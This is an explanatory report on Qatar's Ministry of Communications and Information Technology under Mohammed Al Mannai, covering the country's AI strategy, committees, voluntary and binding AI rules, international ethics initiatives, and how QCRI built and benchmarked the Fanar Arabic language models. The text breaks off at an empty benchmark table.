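# Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology and national AI policy under Mohammed Al Mannai

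## Who makes AI policy in Qatar, and what does the communications ministry control?

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) supervises the country's telecoms and computing sector, runs many of the systems behind its online public services and leads national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai has been its minister since 19 October 2021. Under him, the ministry has issued guidance on AI, sponsored an Arabic-centred language model called Fanar, and signed agreements with American companies to bring AI into government offices. But several institutions share the work. MCIT inherited its AI strategy, a university institute builds Fanar, and the sovereign wealth fund owns the company that is to develop large-scale computing.

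Al Mannai has a physics degree from the American University in Cairo and built his career in telecoms. He was a senior director at Ooredoo, the national operator formerly known as Qtel, before becoming chief executive of the Qatar National Broadband Network. In 2015 he became president of the Communications Regulatory Authority, the telecoms regulator. He also sits on the board of Qatar Foundation, the parent organisation of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). HBKU's computing institute wrote the AI strategy he now carries out.

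Qatar created its first separate ministry for communications and information technology in 2013, replacing a supreme council that dated from 2004. Communications and transport later shared a ministry under Jassim bin Saif Al-Sulaiti, then were separated again when Al Mannai took office. MCIT's functions under Amiri Decree No. 57 of 2021 include developing the sector and carrying out e-government programmes. The ministry operates the government's data centre, the private network that links public bodies and the digital identity that residents use to log in to services. It also arranges framework contracts through which other ministries buy technology. It probably influences how the rest of government uses AI most through its control of the servers, the network and the purchasing terms.

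The Amir, Qatar's head of state, appoints the ministers and issues the laws. The cabinet sends bills to the Shura Council, the legislative council, which makes recommendations and returns them. Gulf Times reported that at one meeting in 2021, the cabinet reviewed the Council's recommendations on bills about parking lots and free zones, took steps to issue the bills, and approved a decision on tax procedure drafted by the finance minister. Cabinet decisions rank below laws and can create a committee or reorganize a ministry. A minister can fill in names and procedures through a ministerial decision. The bodies that run Qatar's AI policy are based on cabinet decisions, not on a law of their own.

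### The 2019 strategy

The strategy MCIT carries out predates Al Mannai's appointment by two years. On 7 February 2019, QCAI, the AI centre of HBKU's Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), released a blueprint for what it called a potential national strategy (QCAI, 2019). Al-Sulaiti announced the strategy's adoption on 29 October 2019 at QITCOM, a technology fair in Doha, according to The Peninsula, a local newspaper (Kumar, 2019).

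Accounts of who wrote the strategy differ slightly. Al-Sulaiti told the fair that "we have developed" it with QCRI and foreign academics, while HBKU's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University's QCRI Plays Major Role* (2019) describes a QCRI blueprint that the government accepted. The published text fits the university's version better, because it reads as advice to the country's leaders and its conclusion still refers to "the proposed strategy".

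QCRI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019) has six pillars: education, data access, employment, business, research and ethics. It describes two roles for Qatar, as a producer of first-rate AI in a few areas of national interest and as a competent consumer of other AI.

They recommended a school curriculum that prepares children from a young age to deal with AI, including by teaching them to reject recommendations that defy common sense. They also wanted fast-track residency for foreign specialists. They proposed a data strategy office that would write data-sharing guidelines, which could become mandatory for government bodies. And they wanted Qatar to lead a diplomatic effort to pool data among countries with small populations, arguing that most countries cannot build AI products for export from their own data alone.

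The employment pillar has the most distinctively Qatari argument. Citizens made up about a tenth of Qatar's 2.5 million residents, and most of the citizens who worked outside the military and security forces had white-collar jobs, mainly in the public sector. In 2016, 23% of working Qatari men and 28% of working Qatari women held clerical jobs, which QCRI considered among the easiest to automate. Employers, meanwhile, could import labour so cheaply that an AI system often cost more than the workers it would replace. QCRI proposed giving businesses financial incentives to adopt AI anyway, and training citizens to manage, build and invest in it.

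For business, QCRI recommended stable regulation and incentives to persuade AI companies to incorporate in Qatar, along with better computing infrastructure. The research pillar put Arabic language processing first. Al Jazeera was already using a QCRI speech-to-text system, and Fanar belongs to the same line of work. QCRI also suggested using the 2022 football World Cup to collect data and try out applications. Under ethics, it asked the government to specify how explainable an algorithm's output must be for different types of decision, and to write a governance framework consistent with international guidelines and Qatari social, cultural and religious norms.

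This is thin as a plan. The recommendations have no costs and almost no dates other than the World Cup, and for most of them it is unclear which public body would do the work.

Nothing appears to have replaced the 2019 strategy by December 2026. The International Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*, a government page that covers a company launch in December 2025, still presents the six pillars as the national strategy. Al Mannai gave a different list in October 2026, when he told a United Nations investment forum in Doha that Qatar had four priorities: sovereign digital infrastructure, skills, the adoption of AI by government and business, and responsible governance. For skills, he cited more than 50,000 training opportunities by 2030, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar building digital economy based on knowledge, innovation* (2026). His example for infrastructure was a deal outside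 his ministry, a $20 billion partnership between the investment firm Brookfield and Qai, the wealth fund's AI company.

### The AI Committee

The AI Committee, an interministerial body at MCIT, sits between the strategy and the ministries that would have to act on it. Its legal basis is Cabinet Decision No. 10 of 2021, which very likely predates Al Mannai's time in office. Gulf Times' *Committee to help implement Qatar Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the draft approved by the cabinet placed the committee in the old Ministry of Transport and Communications, and that combined ministry ended when he took office. The decision's low number also suggests that it was issued early in the year, since in 2026 the cabinet had reached No. 34 by October. Qatar Tribune's *Cabinet okays decision to set up Artificial Intelligence Committee* adds that, under the draft, a QCRI representative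 would be vice-chair.

Al Mannai appointed the committee's members through ministerial Decision No. 10 of 2022, according to MCIT's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee*, and made Hassan Jassim Al Sayed, who was also his adviser for technical affairs, chairman. The other members come from the ministries of interior, commerce and education, HBKU, Qatar University, the Qatar Science and Technology Park, the Qatar National Research Fund and the Qatar Development Bank. The list does not include the central bank, which is the main financial regulator; the National Cyber Security Agency, which is responsible for the privacy law; or the sovereign wealth fund, which is the largest investor.

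MCIT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists seven duties for the committee. It devises ways to implement the 2019 strategy and oversees both that work and the AI programmes that ministries and other state bodies launch. It makes recommendations on training and proposes support for start-ups and research. It also maintains contacts abroad, takes part in conferences and prepares periodic reports on the strategy's progress. None of these duties gives the committee power to make binding rules, impose fines or spend money, and none requires it to publish its progress reports.

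The committee also started late. MCIT announced its first meeting on 20 November 2022, three years after Al-Sulaiti had adopted the strategy. According to MCIT's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee Holds Its First Meeting* (2022), the members reviewed the strategy and agreed to develop an implementation plan with a roadmap of programmes. The World Cup opened in Qatar on the day of the announcement, so the committee could hardly have steered any AI trials that other public bodies may well have run during the tournament.

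### The National Centre for AI

On 3 September 2025 the cabinet approved a draft resolution to reorganise MCIT and establish a National Centre for AI within it (The Peninsula, *Qatar Cabinet approves draft resolution establishing National Center for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Amir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, ratified the final text, Cabinet Decision No. 34 of 2026, on 19 October 2026, five years to the day after Al Mannai became minister. The decision also creates a department for digital training.

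According to Gulf Times' *MCIT to reorganise structure* (2026), the centre has three departments and reports directly to Al Mannai, while other units in the reorganisation come under the ministry's undersecretary. Al-Arab's Arabic-language *«الاتصالات»: إنشاء المركز الوطني للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) gives the fullest account of the centre's duties. The centre is to prepare the national AI strategy and follow up its implementation, develop regulatory frameworks and policies, and help public bodies adopt AI and make more use of data. It will also develop its own platforms and applications and provide technical support.

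The centre can prepare a strategy, whereas the AI Committee's job was to implement one that QCRI had written. Any successor to the 2019 strategy would therefore presumably come from the centre. Many of the centre's other duties overlap with the committee's, and it is unclear whether the committee will continue alongside the centre or be replaced by it. Gulf Times did not name a director or give staff numbers or a budget. As of early December 2026, the centre has legally existed for less than seven weeks, so there is little yet to judge it by.

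### Digital Agenda 2030

MCIT launched Digital Agenda 2030, its broader programme for the digital economy and digital government, in late February 2024, during Al Mannai's tenure. In *Minister's Message*, Al Mannai calls it a "strategic umbrella" for the ministry's objectives, under the Third National Development Strategy, the government-wide plan for 2024–2030. The agenda has six pillars and 23 programmes. AI has no pillar of its own and seems to fall mostly under the one for data and emerging technologies.

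Officials usually sum up the agenda with two targets: 26,000 jobs in information and communications technology (ICT) by 2030 and an economic impact of QAR 40 billion. The jobs target is fairly stable across versions, but the wording of the economic target varies. At the launch, Al Mannai said he expected the impact to reach "nearly QR 40 billion in 2030", according to Qatar News Agency's *Ministry of Communications and Information Technology Launches Digital Agenda 2030* (2024). That most naturally describes a single year. MCIT (2024) wrote in its own headlines that the agenda would generate 40 billion riyals, without specifying a period. The International Media Office now gives a "cumulative annual" impact of QAR 40 billion, or about $11 billion, which could mean either a running total or a yearly amount.

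MCIT's third target, for the ICT sector to contribute up to 3.5% of non-oil GDP by 2030, makes the QAR 40 billion figure (about $11 billion) harder to interpret. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, puts the share at 2.8% when the agenda appeared and the agenda's budget at $3.8 billion, and it equates the 3.5% with $11 billion. But that would make non-oil GDP about $314 billion, and Qatar's entire output in 2024, including gas, was nearer $220 billion. So the QAR 40 billion probably covers more than the sector's own output, perhaps gains in other industries or the sum of several years. Until MCIT explains how it calculated the figure, nobody can tell whether Qatar has met it.

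### Who holds the other powers

Even in digital government, MCIT's core area, the prime minister and interior minister rank above Al Mannai. In 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, set up a steering committee to review digital projects and the links between ministries' systems. He chairs it, and the interior minister is his deputy. The Government Communications Office's *Prime Minister issues decision to establish Smart Government and Digital Excellence Steering* (2025) lists Al Mannai as an ordinary member, alongside the central bank governor.

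In an Oxford Business Group interview, *Mohammed bin Ali bin Mohammed Al Mannai*, Al Mannai said that the national cybersecurity agency leads on security and that his ministry supports it with training exercises. The agency's governance arm also oversees the personal data privacy law, according to a profile by the consultancy Axellect (2025). That gives the agency a say over AI systems that use personal data. The old transport and communications ministry was still issuing guidelines on this subject when QCRI wrote its strategy.

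MCIT shares research funding with the Qatar Research, Development and Innovation Council. The two launched a joint AI research programme in February 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Qatar unveils national AI programme to accelerate research and economic growth*). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the sovereign wealth fund, has the largest sums. Its subsidiary Qai has a partnership with Brookfield that is nominally worth more than five times the reported budget of Digital Agenda 2030.

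| Body | What it controls | Its connection to MCIT |
|---|---|---|
| MCIT | AI strategy and policy; shared government systems; the AI Committee and the National Centre for AI | Al Mannai answers to the cabinet and the Amir |
| National Cyber Security Agency | Cybersecurity; oversight of the data privacy law | MCIT supports it with training |
| Qatar Central Bank | Supervision of banks, including their use of AI | Its governor sits with Al Mannai on the prime minister's committee |
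| Qatar Research, Development and Innovation Council | Research grants | Joint funding of AI research |
| QCRI | Development of Fanar | MCIT sponsors Fanar and carries out the strategy QCRI wrote |
| QIA, with Qai | Investment capital; AI infrastructure | Separate ownership; Al Mannai cites Qai's plans as part of national policy |

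## What rules has Qatar set for AI, and what does it propose abroad?

When the Shura Council debated AI governance in April 2026, Qatar had no law specifically for AI. MCIT had published two sets of voluntary ethics guidelines and drafted a national policy. The binding rules that applied to AI were mainly a 2016 data privacy law and a central bank guideline for licensed financial firms.

| Text | Issuer | Who it covers | Force |
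|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and Guidelines for Ethical Use of AI (2025) | MCIT | Companies, public bodies, students and the public | Voluntary |
| Principles and Guidelines for Ethical Development and Deployment of AI (2025) | MCIT | Developers and deployers | Voluntary |
| Draft National AI Policy (2025) | MCIT | Developers, deployers and end users, except national security institutions | Draft, open for consultation in December 2025 |
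| Artificial Intelligence Guideline (2024) | Qatar Central Bank | Licensed financial firms | Binding requirements |
| Guidelines for Secure Adoption and Usage of AI | National Cyber Security Agency | Any organisation | Discretionary |
| Law No. 13 of 2016 | The state | Organisations that process personal data | Binding |

### MCIT's two ethics guidelines

MCIT published two sets of guidelines in 2025, one for users of AI and one for developers and deployers (organisations that put an AI system into service). Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Outlines Efforts to Establish Regulatory Ethical Frameworks for AI Use* (2025) described them as recent in late May. The groups overlap, since a ministry that buys a chatbot for its website is a deployer and its staff may also be users. GCC LexAI's *AI Guidelines En* (2025), a machine-written summary from a database of Gulf regulations, lists government bodies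 among the users, alongside private companies, students and the public.

*Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Qatar*, by the law firm Al Ansari Associate, lists the main principles for AI developers and deployers: human oversight and accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness, privacy, and security and resilience. Developers and deployers should also manage risks throughout a system's life and consider its effects on society and the environment. None of the listed principles is specific to catastrophic risks or to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

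Little in the list is specific to Qatar. Hassan Jassim Al Sayed, who chairs the AI Committee, cited the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO's ethical framework as models at a Doha conference in May 2025, according to Qatar News Agency's *Communications Ministry Highlights Best Ethical Standards for Using Technology*. The local element is an expectation that AI systems will respect Qatari values and cultural norms. GCC LexAI's *AI Guidelines Developers EN* (2025) adds that developers should adapt the guidelines to their own situation. This flexibility is sensible for guidelines that cover both hospitals and games studios, but it also makes them hard to break, because a developer could defend quite different choices as adaptation.

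The law firm and the database both describe the guidelines for developers and deployers as non-binding. Al Ansari Associate nonetheless considers them a growing benchmark for good governance and a possible basis for future obligations. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has some interest in that view, though it may well be right. MCIT could give the principles force without waiting for a law by making them conditions for suppliers in its framework contracts for government technology.

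### An example: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a ministry buys software that scores job applications and sends the top 20 to an interview panel. On a reasonable reading of MCIT's principles, a named official would answer for the shortlist and be able to overrule it. The ministry would tell applicants that software had scored them, and someone could explain a low score. Before using the tool, staff would compare its scores across groups, such as men and women, and do so again after each update. They would also check whether applicants could raise their scores by stuffing a CV with keywords.

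The fairness test would be awkward to apply because Qatari public employers give citizens priority in hiring. The ministry would first have to separate the preferences it intends from those that entered the software by accident.

An MCIT speaker went somewhat further at the World Summit AI conference in December 2025. Qatar News Agency's *World Summit AI Ministry of Communications Highlights Importance of Public Private Sectors* (2025) reported his view that organisations should judge an AI system's risk by the data it uses, the people it serves and the impact of its results. He also wanted users to be able to contest AI-based decisions, and he encouraged independent review. A hiring tool would be fairly high-risk by his criteria because it handles personal histories and affects livelihoods. The European Union's AI Act classes many employment systems as high-risk and requires risk assessments,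 documentation and human oversight for them.

The mandatory part in Qatar is the data privacy law, Law No. 13 of 2016, which applies because CVs contain personal data. The ministry would need a lawful basis to process them and would have to notify applicants, respect their rights over their data and keep the files secure. If the software company stored the CVs abroad, the restrictions on cross-border transfers would apply, and a leak could trigger the duty to report breaches. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, says that AI systems should process personal data only for lawful purposes defined in advance and use no more of it than they need. The ministry therefore probably couldn't use old applications in an unrelated AI project just because it had them on file.

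A ministry that ignored MCIT's guidelines would face no penalty under them. The AI Committee could raise the matter but cannot impose fines. The National Cyber Security Agency could act if the ministry broke the privacy law. As of 2025, however, Chambers counted no more than a handful of publicly announced fines or actions by Qatar's data protection regulators, and the regulators had not named the companies involved.

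A rejected applicant who went to court would also have to show that the software had treated them unfairly and that this was why they were rejected, probably without seeing how it scored anyone else. Mondaq's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, says fault and causation are hard to prove when an autonomous system is involved. The privacy law would offer little help if a tool ranked people unfairly, because it could do so while handling every CV lawfully.

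### Stricter rules for banks, looser ones for security

Banks face firmer requirements when they use AI. Qatar Central Bank issued its Artificial Intelligence Guideline in September 2024, according to the Law Library of Congress (2024), several months before MCIT's ethics guidelines appeared. Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, reports that the guideline binds licensed financial firms that use, develop or deploy AI. These firms must have an AI strategy and assess the risks of their systems. The guideline also covers human oversight, data governance, security and how firms manage a system from design to retirement.

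According to Chambers, financial firms must explain to customers how AI systems process their data and get their explicit consent first. Firms should also tell customers when an AI-driven decision affects them, and explain the reasoning. If a bank uses AI to reject a loan application, the applicant therefore has a clearer claim to an explanation than someone whose job application a ministry rejects using AI.

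The difference probably reflects the regulators' powers more than the risks. The central bank licenses the firms it supervises and can attach conditions to how they operate. MCIT does not license every company or public body that uses AI, so it cannot impose conditions on all of them in the same way.

The National Cyber Security Agency took the opposite approach in its own guidelines, a book in Arabic and English on adopting AI securely. Organisations may choose the practices and controls that suit them, according to Mondaq's *The National Cyber Security Agency Launches Guidelines for Safe Artificial Intelligence Use*. A small shop and a gas company need different defences, but with this much discretion, an organisation can adopt very few of the controls without clearly doing anything wrong.

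### The Draft National AI Policy

MCIT next drew up a national AI policy, and a summary came out before the public consultation. Middle East AI News' *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation* dates the ministry's National AI Policy Brief to September 2025. GCC LexAI's *FINAL National AI Policy Executive Summary EN* (2025) describes its text in almost the same words, so the two are probably one document. Despite the "FINAL" in the file name, MCIT put a draft of the policy out for public comment in December. Johnson (2025) reported the consultation in *MCIT unveils national policies to advance digital economy* on 21 December, and comments were still open ten days later, according to Sultan Al-Abdulla & Partners' *Ministry Of Communications And Information Technology Launches Public Consultation* (2025).

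An undated page on MCIT's website lists the policy as "Upcoming", and it is unclear whether the ministry has adopted it since the consultation. The National Centre for AI, created in the October 2026 reorganisation, is now responsible for developing AI policies, so it would presumably take over any unfinished work on the text.

The draft has five pillars: digital infrastructure, data and information, human capabilities, institutional capabilities, and AI governance. For the first three, GCC LexAI lists secure computing that can grow with demand, high-quality datasets that different systems can share, and a supply of trained people. Under governance, the policy would classify AI systems by risk and make AI decisions more transparent.

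The 2019 strategy had six pillars, while MCIT's draft has five. The draft has no separate pillars for employment, business or research, but adds pillars for computing infrastructure and the capacity of institutions. QCRI's strategists worried about what AI would do to Qatari clerks and how the country could sell AI products. MCIT's draft gives more prominence to what the state needs to run and supervise AI.

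A risk-based classification sorts systems by how much harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous ones. GCC LexAI's summary doesn't list the classes or their duties, and whether the policy changes anything will depend on those details. If MCIT put recruitment in a high-risk class, the ministry in the hiring example might have to commission an outside audit. Otherwise, it might not have to do anything new.

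The policy would apply to AI developers, deployers and end users in the public and private sectors, but would exclude "institutions dealing with national security". This wording exempts organisations, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes. A security agency's payroll or hiring software might therefore be exempt along with its surveillance tools, while a hospital using the same software would have to comply. MCIT could limit the exemption by defining the exempt institutions tightly.

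*A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*, a 2023 policy paper, had already recommended that Qatar classify AI applications by risk. The paper compared the main foreign models: AI innovation led by private companies in the United States, deployment at industrial scale in China and a rights-based framework in the European Union. It also recommended tying AI governance to the human, social, economic and environmental pillars of Qatar National Vision 2030, the country's long-term development plan. MCIT readily followed this second recommendation, as most Qatari policies cite the Vision. By late 2025, risk classes appeared only in the draft policy. The paper may have had little influence even on that draft, because the EU was popularizing the same idea at the time.

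MCIT consulted on five other policies alongside the AI policy. The most relevant to AI companies is a framework for regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before the ordinary rules fully apply. If MCIT adopts both policies, evidence from sandbox tests could help it decide which risk class an AI system belongs in.

### The Shura Council debate

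The Shura Council discussed AI governance on 27 April 2026. According to the Shura Council (2026), members worried that technology was moving faster than legislation, and they raised algorithmic bias, data protection, privacy and intellectual property. They asked who would be legally liable for harm that AI systems cause. They also discussed changes in the labour market and Qatar's reliance on foreign technology. Members broadly agreed that international practice favours proportionate rules, which manage risks while leaving room for innovation.

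The Council's account mentions no concern about catastrophic misuse, loss of human control or frontier models. The closest concern it mentions is dependence on foreign technology, which members treated as a question of digital sovereignty, meaning national control over data and systems. That is a reasonable priority for a small country that buys much of its technology abroad, but such a country also depends on foreign developers' safety testing, which members don't seem to have discussed.

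The Council sent the matter to its Health, General Services and the Environment Committee, which is to examine it and report back. Middle East AI News describes the matter as a motion to draft an AI law, but the Council's own report refers only to "the motion" and does not mention an instruction to write a bill. The report's headline says the Council referred draft legislation to committees, but that legislation dealt with voluntary work in the Gulf states and with the State Audit Bureau. No AI bill was before the Council that day, and Middle East AI News confirms that nobody had yet proposed one.

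Unlike guidelines, a law could assign liability, give people like the rejected applicant a right to an explanation and let a regulator impose penalties. MCIT's draft policy could at most prepare for such a law by defining the risk classes it would use.

### The Doha Declaration and the Geneva speech

Qatar has also hosted and launched AI ethics initiatives for an international audience. On 28 May 2025 its National Human Rights Committee adopted the Doha Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. Digital Policy Alert's *National Human Rights Commission adopted Doha Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United Nations (UN) Development Programme, the UN human rights office and a global association of national human rights institutions among the declaration's partners. Digital Policy Alert classifies the declaration as a multilateral agreement, which probably overstates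 its legal weight, since human rights committees do not normally conclude treaties for their governments.

In a speech at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, Al Mannai set three priorities, according to the summary in Gulf Times' *Qatar announces launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* (2026). Countries should narrow the gaps between them in computing, data and talent. They should make their AI rules interoperable, so that a system built to comply in one country does not need rebuilding for another. Human rights and "meaningful human oversight" should remain central to public trust in AI.

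The first two priorities suit a small country, which has little data of its own and gains a lot from rules that foreign suppliers already meet. The third is less consistent with practice in Qatar, where human oversight is a voluntary principle for most organisations outside finance, and the speech did not commit the country to changing that. None of the three priorities dealt specifically with frontier models or catastrophic risk.

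### The Global Alliance for AI Ethics

In the same speech, Al Mannai announced the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE). HBKU founded and hosts the alliance, though news reports described it as a launch by the State of Qatar. It aims to bring a wider range of ethical and cultural traditions into the technical standards and regulations that govern AI. Mohammed Ghaly, who co-chairs the alliance and directs HBKU's Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics, argues that Western voices have dominated the debate and left other major civilisations "digitally marginalized".

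This argument has some merit, since MCIT's own guidelines drew on OECD and UNESCO texts, and developers have much less Arabic than English material for training and testing their models. But a local norm can conflict with a widely recognised right, for instance over what a chatbot may tell a user about leaving a religion, and the launch announcements include no method for settling such cases. HBKU also wants to move the discussion from a "prohibition-focused" model to one that encourages innovation, according to Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*. That could mean designing systems better from the start, or just setting fewer limits.

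The alliance has two main projects. A Global AI Ethics Observatory is meant to audit AI systems independently, score them on ethics and compare them. A Global Heritage AI Project is meant to digitise neglected cultural and scholarly archives, along with material in Arabic and other languages that have little digital text. The archive project could produce useful training data, and HBKU has expertise in this kind of work.

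The observatory is more ambitious, but scoring Arabic language models would give it a conflict of interest, because it is at HBKU, whose computing institute builds one of them, Fanar. It could address this by publishing its test questions and letting outsiders repeat the scoring. The observatory might also extend its ethical scoring to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, but HBKU did not announce any plan to do so.

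State media have made larger claims for the initiative. Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE* quotes Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology and cybersecurity expert, who describes it as building a global governance model on shared standards, much as countries have done in civil aviation. He recommends that companies be required to assess risks before launching a system and to disclose its training data, and that countries recognise one another's compliance checks. HBKU's announcement does not commit the alliance to any of this. Aviation standards work because governments agree to enforce them, whereas GAAIE has invited universities, civil society groups and policymakers to join a collaborative network.

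The launch announcement named no member states and gave no budget. An advisory board met UN-nominated experts in Geneva to start planning work with other institutions, including the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supported the meeting. Neither the observatory nor the heritage project appears to have published any results by early December 2026, five months after the launch.

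## What is Fanar, and how good is it?

Fanar, Arabic for "lighthouse", is a family of AI models for Arabic and English, with a public chatbot and an interface for software developers. Its core is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. Separate models handle speech, images, translation, poetry and questions about Islam. In QCRI's own tests, the current version, Fanar 2.0, clearly outperforms its predecessor. It also usually scores a few points higher than the Google model it is based on in Arabic language and culture, but lower in mathematics and following instructions.

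### Who builds it and who sponsors it

QCRI builds and runs Fanar, and official accounts differ slightly on MCIT's role. According to MCIT, Al Mannai presented Fanar at the 2024 Qatar Economic Forum as a collaboration between his ministry, QCRI and others. The prime minister unveiled the first version at the World Summit AI in Doha that December, and the Government Communications Office's *His Excellency the Prime Minister unveils Fanar a breakthrough in Arabic AI* credits a partnership between MCIT and HBKU. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) are more specific, writing in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* that all the design, development and implementation took place at QCRI, with MCIT as sponsor.

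It is unclear how much MCIT has paid, under what contract, or whether it has a say in how QCRI deploys the model. HBKU's project record, *Fanar Arabic-Centric Large Language Model*, lists dates from November 2023 to June 2026 but no funding amount.

### Why Arabic is hard for language models

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but only about 0.5% of web text is in Arabic, compared with 46% in English. Language models are trained mostly on web text, so their training data contains far less Arabic than English, especially on science and technology.

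The Arabic in language models' training data is not uniform. Newspapers and officials use Modern Standard Arabic, which nobody speaks as a first language. People use regional dialects in conversation and on social media, and these have no standard spelling and can be mutually unintelligible.

Word formation makes the shortage worse. Arabic builds words by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into patterns. The root k-t-b gives *kitab* (book), *kutub* (books), *katib* (writer) and *maktaba* (library). Prefixes and suffixes add what English often expresses in separate words, such as "the" or "their". One root can produce hundreds of forms, many of them rare in the training text. Most writing also leaves out short vowels, so the letters *ktb* could mean "books" or "he wrote", and the model has to infer which from context.

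### Fanar 1.0

The first version of Fanar used two language models, Fanar Star and Fanar Prime. QCRI trained Star from scratch on about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 40% were Arabic, 50% English and 10% computer code. QCRI built Prime by taking Gemma 2, a Google model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and training it further on the same data as Star. Star has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and Prime has 9 billion. Fanar sent scientific and reasoning questions to Prime and most others to Star.

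Prime, the model built on Google's Gemma 2, was much stronger than Star. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English, Prime scored 71% and Star 47%, where guessing would give 25%. On an Arabic version of MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, Prime scored 8.9 and Star 6.9. Google's own chat version of Gemma 2 also scored 8.9, so QCRI's extra training made little difference on this test. Human testers disliked about 15% of Fanar's answers, mostly because of factual errors, and Abbas and colleagues concluded that they needed bigger models.

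The government called Fanar a "pioneering Arabic AI model" at its launch, but it was not the first large language model for Arabic. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) cites 2023 papers on two earlier ones, Jais and AceGPT, and a 2024 paper on a third, ALLaM. QCRI's engineers compared Fanar 1.0 with all three. HBKU's *Fanar 2.0 strengthens Arabic-language AI through deeper intelligence and advanced bilingual reasoning* calls Fanar Qatar's first Arabic generative AI platform, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Fanar also combined text, speech, images and Islamic sources in one service, which may be a better reason to call it pioneering.

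### How QCRI built Fanar 2.0

HBKU launched Fanar 2.0 at the World Summit AI in December 2025, and a technical paper followed in March. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that QCRI replaced both language models with one, Fanar-27B. It started from Gemma-3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter Google model whose weights (the parameter values) anyone can download.

QCRI first gave Gemma more text to learn from, in three separate runs:

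- The first used 50 billion tokens of carefully selected Arabic, English and code.
- The second used 70 billion tokens and added educational web pages.
- The third used 30 billion tokens, mostly English texts alongside their Arabic translations.

After each run, the engineers tried a short "annealing" phase of 8 billion tokens, in which the model changes less and less until it settles. All three runs beat Gemma's average Arabic score after annealing. Before it, none had, and the third had scored six points lower than Gemma.

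QCRI then merged the three models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with 60% from the first run and 20% from each of the others. The merged model scored 66.6% on a set of Arabic tests, compared with 63.3% for the original Gemma, and its English score barely changed. This comparison is the clearest measure of the extra text's effect, because both models are the same size and neither had yet been trained to hold a conversation.

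The headline figure for this stage is about 120 billion tokens, which matches the first two runs alone. The three models in the merge were trained on about 166 billion in total. Either way, QCRI used far less text than the trillion tokens used to train Fanar 1.0, because Gemma had already been trained extensively.

In the next stage, post-training, QCRI trained the model to act as an assistant. It used about 4 million example exchanges, then longer documents, then a smaller high-quality set to restore skills that the long documents had weakened. It then trained the model on 280,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some of them based on replies that Fanar's users had disliked. QCRI also trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions that an earlier version had answered with invented facts. For reasoning in Arabic, QCRI used Alibaba's Qwen models to solve problems in Arabic and kept only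 the solutions with correct final answers as training material. The stage ended with another weighted merge.

QCRI did all this on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The extra training on text took about 75,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on the whole cluster.

### A zakat question, step by step

Suppose a user who has held 200,000 riyals in savings for a year asks Fanar how much zakat, the alms that Islam requires, they owe. The usual rate is 2.5% of the full amount once savings exceed a minimum threshold, so the user owes 5,000 riyals. A language model working alone might well get this right, but it might also make an arithmetic error or misquote a supporting verse.

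Fanar handles the question in stages:

1. A filter checks it against a list of blocked terms and looks for signs of an attack on the system.
2. A Gemma model rewrites the question if it depends on earlier messages, for example "and on my savings?"
3. Classifiers recognise a religious topic and send the question to Fanar-Sadiq, the component for Islamic content.
4. Fanar-Sadiq has nine specialist tools, including ones for Islamic law, inheritance and prayer times. Its own classifier picks the zakat calculator.
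5. The calculator extracts the sum from the question and applies fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same result. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes further checks for numerical consistency.
6. If the reply quotes the Quran, a validator compares the quotation with the canonical text and replaces it if necessary.
7. FanarGuard, the safety filter, checks the finished reply.

The fourth step is probably the weak point. QCRI tested the classifier on 705 real user questions, and it chose the right tool for 90.1% of them. At that rate, about one question in ten goes to the wrong tool, and the calculator's accuracy doesn't help users whose questions never reach it. The calculator can also misread a question and give the wrong answer even if it applies the rules correctly.

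Specialist components also make a large difference in poetry. When two linguists rated poems out of 10 for how poetic they were, Fanar-27B averaged 0.8, while Fanar-Diwan, a much smaller model that QCRI trained on classical verse, averaged 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat both, averaging 5.7.

Fanar-Sadiq also provides the clearest evidence of use. It runs on two large Islamic websites, IslamWeb and IslamOnline, and has processed millions of queries, according to Abbas and colleagues. It is unclear how many people use the general chatbot.

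### How good is it?

QCRI's headline results compare Fanar-27B with the older Fanar Prime. The score on ArabicMMLU, a test of knowledge in Arabic, rose from 67.4 to 74.7. On MMMLU, an Arabic translation of MMLU, it rose from 58.3 to 67.4, and on MMLU itself from 71.3 to 78.9. The new model is three times the size of the old one and starts from a newer version of Google's Gemma, so much of the gain may come from Google's work.

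The table also includes Google's own chat version of Gemma-3-27B and two other Arabic models, Karnak from Egypt's Applied Innovation Center and Jais-2 from the Emirati company Inception. All scores come from QCRI, and higher is better.

| Test | Fanar 1.0 (9B) | Fanar 2.0 (27B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Karnak (40B) | Jais-2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
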